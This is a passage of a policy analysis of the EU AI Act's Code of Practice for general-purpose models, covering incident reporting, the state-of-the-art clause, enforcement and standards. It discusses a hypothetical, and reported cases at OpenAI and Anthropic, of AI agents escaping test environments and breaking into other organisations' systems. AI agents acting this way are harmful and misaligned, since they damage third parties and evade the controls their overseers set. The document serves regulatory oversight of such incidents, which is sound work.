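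The Code still addresses internal use. Its glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself, and Measure 4.2 applies to the development and use of a model as well as its sale. In the Model Report, the company must state whether it uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and describe how it expects to develop the model further, including with the help of other AI systems. The AI Office could therefore learn about internal use from the report on a model that is for sale, although it would get no full report on a model used only internally.

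The December draft was much broader. It would have required companies to assess a model before deploying it "internally or externally", document the evidence fully in a Model Report, and carry out further assessments while the model was in use. The final text instead ties the full assessment to placing the model on the market. The chairs may have decided that the Act did not allow them to go further.

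Recital 97 of the Act makes the boundary less clear than Papadatos suggests. It exempts a provider's own model if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a company's next commercial model might be essential to that product. The company could reply that its engineers would have built the product anyway, only more slowly. Signatories must read the chapter together with any AI Office guidance on the Act, so the Commission can clarify much of this boundary without rewriting the Code.

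SaferAI's framework applies from training onwards, so it would not distinguish between models that go on sale and those that don't. The Code requires lighter tests throughout a model's life, but if the model never goes on sale, the Code does not guarantee any of the outside checks that SaferAI proposed.

### A break-in by a company's own agents

Suppose a signatory is testing how well its AI agents can hack. The agents get out of the test environment and break into another company's computers, and on 20 July the signatory concludes that its agents were probably responsible. If the break-in is a serious cybersecurity breach under Measure 9.3, the initial report is due by 25 July.

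A cyberattack by the signatory's own agents on another company seems to fit that category well. The signatory could still argue that it had no duty to report the attack, because the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't list cybersecurity breaches as such. The definition lists consequences such as death, serious harm to property and disruption of critical infrastructure, and under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's own. If the agents were running on an unreleased model, the signatory could also argue that the model was outside the Act.

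Neither argument is especially strong. Measure 9.3 explicitly mentions cyberattacks, and Commitment 9 covers incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which, according to the chapter's first recital, includes development before a model goes on the market. The better reading is that the signatory has to report the break-in. But the Code does not require the signatory to publish the report, so other developers running the same kind of test might learn nothing from the attack.

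## Enforcement, the state-of-the-art clause and technical standards

The chairs finished the Code in July 2025, but what it requires of companies can still change. Several measures require methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", and a method that qualifies one year may not qualify the next. Because SaferAI publishes methods, the clause lets it influence EU practice independently of anything it said during the drafting.

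### The state-of-the-art clause

The Code applies the phrase "state of the art" to a signatory's whole safety framework and to its methods for testing models, modelling risks and estimating them. The glossary, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, defines the phrase as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is whatever the providers of models with systemic risk accept among themselves as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks.

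The difference matters because there are so few providers; the chairs assumed while drafting that only 5 to 15 would have to follow the chapter. If the Code had required only best practice, those companies could have kept the standard low by all neglecting the same thing. For example, if none of them published a numerical risk estimate, simply rating a risk "moderate" might well count as best practice, but it would be harder to call that the forefront of research.

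*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which Campos co-wrote, covers only what companies do. It is therefore useful evidence of best practice but is not enough to determine what is state of the art.

Part of the clause also binds companies that have not signed the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* lists state-of-the-art model evaluations among the duties in the AI Act itself, so Meta must carry them out too. The Code also calls for state-of-the-art risk modelling and estimation.

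### How a published method could become an expectation

Suppose a signatory's managers discuss the risk of cyberattacks and record it as "moderate". A research group then publishes a method that breaks an attack into steps and estimates the probability of each, and other researchers repeat the work with similar results. The AI Office can now ask the signatory which method it used and why that method is state of the art. Measure 10.1 requires the signatory to have kept its justification. The signatory can adopt the new method, show that its own is at least as good, or argue that the new one is not ready for use. If it does none of these, the AI Office could conclude that it has broken Measure 3.4, even though the text of the Code has not changed.

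A less advanced method is allowed if it can conclusively rule out systemic risk, but a company with a very capable model could seldom use this exception for cyberattacks. It could more easily use the latitude in Measure 3.4, doing the whole calculation with a state-of-the-art method and still reporting only "moderate". The AI Office could ask for the underlying figures, but the public would not see them.

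In his August 2025 talk, Campos described the state-of-the-art clause as a pipeline from research to adoption. Before the Code, a researcher had to persuade a company to adopt a method, and the company would probably refuse if the method cost anything. Under the Code, he saw "substantial chances" that the AI Office could ask for a method within eight or twelve months if the work was good and the Office noticed it. He named risk modelling and estimation as areas where this route is direct. He added that SaferAI works on both, so he had an interest in the route working.

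SaferAI published its cyber risk models in December 2025, so Campos's eight to twelve months would end between August and December 2026. It is not publicly known whether the AI Office has asked any company to use these models or any other named method. When the Commission has publicly described its questions to companies, it has mentioned security, outside evaluation and monitoring, but not risk estimation.

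Outsiders might not hear of such a request anyway. According to the European Commission, the signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. The AI Office could tell signatories in the taskforce what it now regards as state of the art, without publishing anything.

The AI Office also has to know about a method before it can ask for it. In their July 2025 statement, the chairs warned that nobody at the office had the job of following frontier AI development and working out what it meant for the office. They asked for a foresight unit to do this.

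### The Oxford proposal

Neither the Act nor the Code specifies who decides what is state of the art. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati et al., 2026) proposes an answer. This memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and The Future Society, a think tank, appeared on 29 April 2026. SaferAI took part through Papadatos, one of the 17 authors, though his share of the work is unknown. His co-authors include Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of the Code, and Anna Wisakanto, who helped develop the alternative method based on broad bands.

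Eder and colleagues argue that providers cannot settle the state of the art by themselves, because the Code places it beyond best practice, and best practice already means what providers accept. They would let anyone, including academics and civil society, advance the state of the art if their claim passes a check such as peer review or independent reproduction.

A measure would have to meet three criteria:

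- availability: companies can actually carry it out, even if its inventors keep some details secret for security reasons;
- proportionality: its benefits justify its burden, with more burden acceptable where the risk is high or uncertain;
- verifiability: independent people can examine the evidence for it.

SaferAI's cyber risk models show how much the state-of-the-art clause leaves to judgement. The models would probably count as available, since SaferAI has publicly described the method and carried it out. It is less clear whether they are proportionate, because the method needs so many expert judgements. Outsiders can check the calculations, but nobody can yet compare the results with recorded losses. Someone would also have to decide whether the extra precision over Wisakanto's bands is real and worth the resources.

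Under the proposed procedure, the AI Office makes that decision. The first step is to look for gaps in current risk management. *Open Problems*, by Ziosi and colleagues including Murray, already identifies many of them. Next, anyone with a method that fills a gap sends the evidence to the AI Office. The AI Office then assesses it, with help from the Scientific Panel of independent experts where necessary, and announces whether the state of the art has changed.

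The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary of the memo, adds five recommendations. The AI Office would issue guidance on how to judge a method, open secure channels for submitting evidence, give the Scientific Panel a formal role, consult expert networks regularly, and keep a register of the measures that currently count as state of the art.

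The best objection to the clause is that a company cannot obey a rule whose content changes whenever somebody publishes a paper. The register would address this, because companies would know what to do and from when. But they might then treat the register as a checklist and ignore anything newer, so the AI Office would have to update it often enough to prevent that.

The argument also suits the people making it, because research organisations would gain a formal route for presenting their methods to a regulator, and SaferAI would be among the first to benefit. The memo's reading of the glossary is still convincing, because "beyond best practice" would mean very little if providers alone decided what it covered. But the memo does not bind the AI Office, and a company could defend a narrower reading.

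### The first four months of enforcement

The clause matters only if the AI Office can enforce it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission has been able to request information, obtain access to models and have them recalled since 2 August 2026. Under Article 101 of the Act, it can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's higher maximum of 7% applies to banned practices, such as the "nudification" apps described in The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

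The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, found the requests less simple than the title suggests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not say which companies had received them. The EU had sent more than 30 by the time The New Indian Express published *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

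Much of the attention has gone to real break-ins of the kind discussed above. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems.

Accounts differ on when the AI Office first asked about these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the office had already sent requests to both companies. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the Euronews story, the office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. In November, however, Virkkunen said that the first requests were general ones about outside testing and monitoring, and that specific questions about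 the incidents went to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. Both accounts could be true, because the early requests also asked whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But she said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which had happened in Europe. She also said that companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A reporting deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of an incident does not help much in such cases.

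It is also uncertain whether the Act covers these tests, and only a court can settle the question. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, warn that this exemption leaves Europeans unprotected. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replies that the Act applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

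As of mid-October, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty, and the reports from November and early December mention neither. Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations could follow.

The AI Office may not have the staff for many of them. It employs about 125 people, but the chairs wanted 200 working on the Act, including 100 in the AI safety unit. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years, up from the handful it first covered. The EU can also have trouble getting access to models. After US export control orders, it took the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

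### Campos's forecast for mid-2026

In August 2025, Campos made a "rough guess" that companies would have to fulfil 75% of the Code's commitments by mid-2026. He seems to have had the enforcement date wrong, because he also said that enforcement for new models had in principle begun on 2 August 2025. Only the legal duties began then, and in mid-2026 the AI Office could not yet compel a company to fulfil any of the commitments.

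Companies may still have met many of them voluntarily. Campos had been surprised when company representatives said they gave the Code a much higher priority than the Seoul commitments. But nobody has published which signatories meet which commitments, so the 75% cannot be checked. The Commission has publicly mentioned subjects that fall under three of the ten commitments: risk analysis, security and incident reporting. The unpublished questions about Article 55 may cover more.

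Campos was closer on how enforcement would proceed. He expected the AI Office to start with certain areas and increase the pressure gradually, and it has. He also thought it could fine a holdout such as Meta within a year or a year and a half, or by about February 2027.

He was more hopeful about what the Code would do for the best companies than for the worst. He expected the worst to do the minimum they could get away with, and doubted that the EU alone could make them manage risk well. Anyone can still use a new method of risk estimation, even if enforcement is weak.

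### European standards

A technical standard could eventually matter more than the AI Office's view of the state of the art. JTC 21, the joint committee on AI run by CEN and CENELEC, writes the harmonised standards for the AI Act. National standards bodies send delegations of experts to the committee, and SaferAI staff attended as members of such delegations in Copenhagen in November 2025.

Most of the committee's work for the Act, including the risk-management standard that Gealy co-leads, concerns high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act covers these systems in a different part from general-purpose models. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to be in force, and it is unclear whether the committee has started one.

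The Code exists mainly because standardisation is slow. As the think tank interface explains, writing a European standard can take years, and the duties for general-purpose models were due to apply in August 2025. The Act therefore lets providers rely on a code until a standard is available. According to the chapter's recitals, signatories may also be able to rely on international standards, to the extent that these cover the same matters.

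A harmonised standard would carry the presumption of conformity that the Code lacks, which could work against SaferAI. For example, a future standard might accept broad bands for risk estimates while the AI Office regards step-by-step probabilities as state of the art. If a company followed the standard, the AI Office would have to overcome the presumption before it could demand more. The standards committee is also less likely than the Code's chairs were to adopt a rule that companies dislike, because it needs consensus. SaferAI therefore has good reason to attend the committee's meetings, even though a standard for these models may not appear for years.

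### Revising the Code

The Act sets no date for revising the Code. Article 56 requires the AI Office and the AI Board to regularly monitor and evaluate whether codes achieve their objectives (quoted in Taylor Wessing, 2025). Under the same article, the AI Office must also encourage the review and adaptation of codes, particularly as new standards emerge.

The chairs wanted a more predictable process and recommended reviews at regular intervals, such as every two years. Independent experts and other stakeholders would take part, but the reviews would involve less work than the original drafting. On a two-year schedule, the first review would fall in mid-2027. The chairs would have allowed emergency changes with immediate effect only in very rare cases. Between reviews, the AI Office would publish guidance on how to comply as the technology develops.

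SaferAI does not appear to have published a proposal for a revised Code, though its staff have criticised the present one. Papadatos wants regulators to set limits, and that could become an amendment. Campos criticised the Code's treatment of whistleblowers and public transparency, but he suggested that other jurisdictions, including the United States for transparency, should do what the Code had not. He may therefore not have expected the EU to return to either subject soon.
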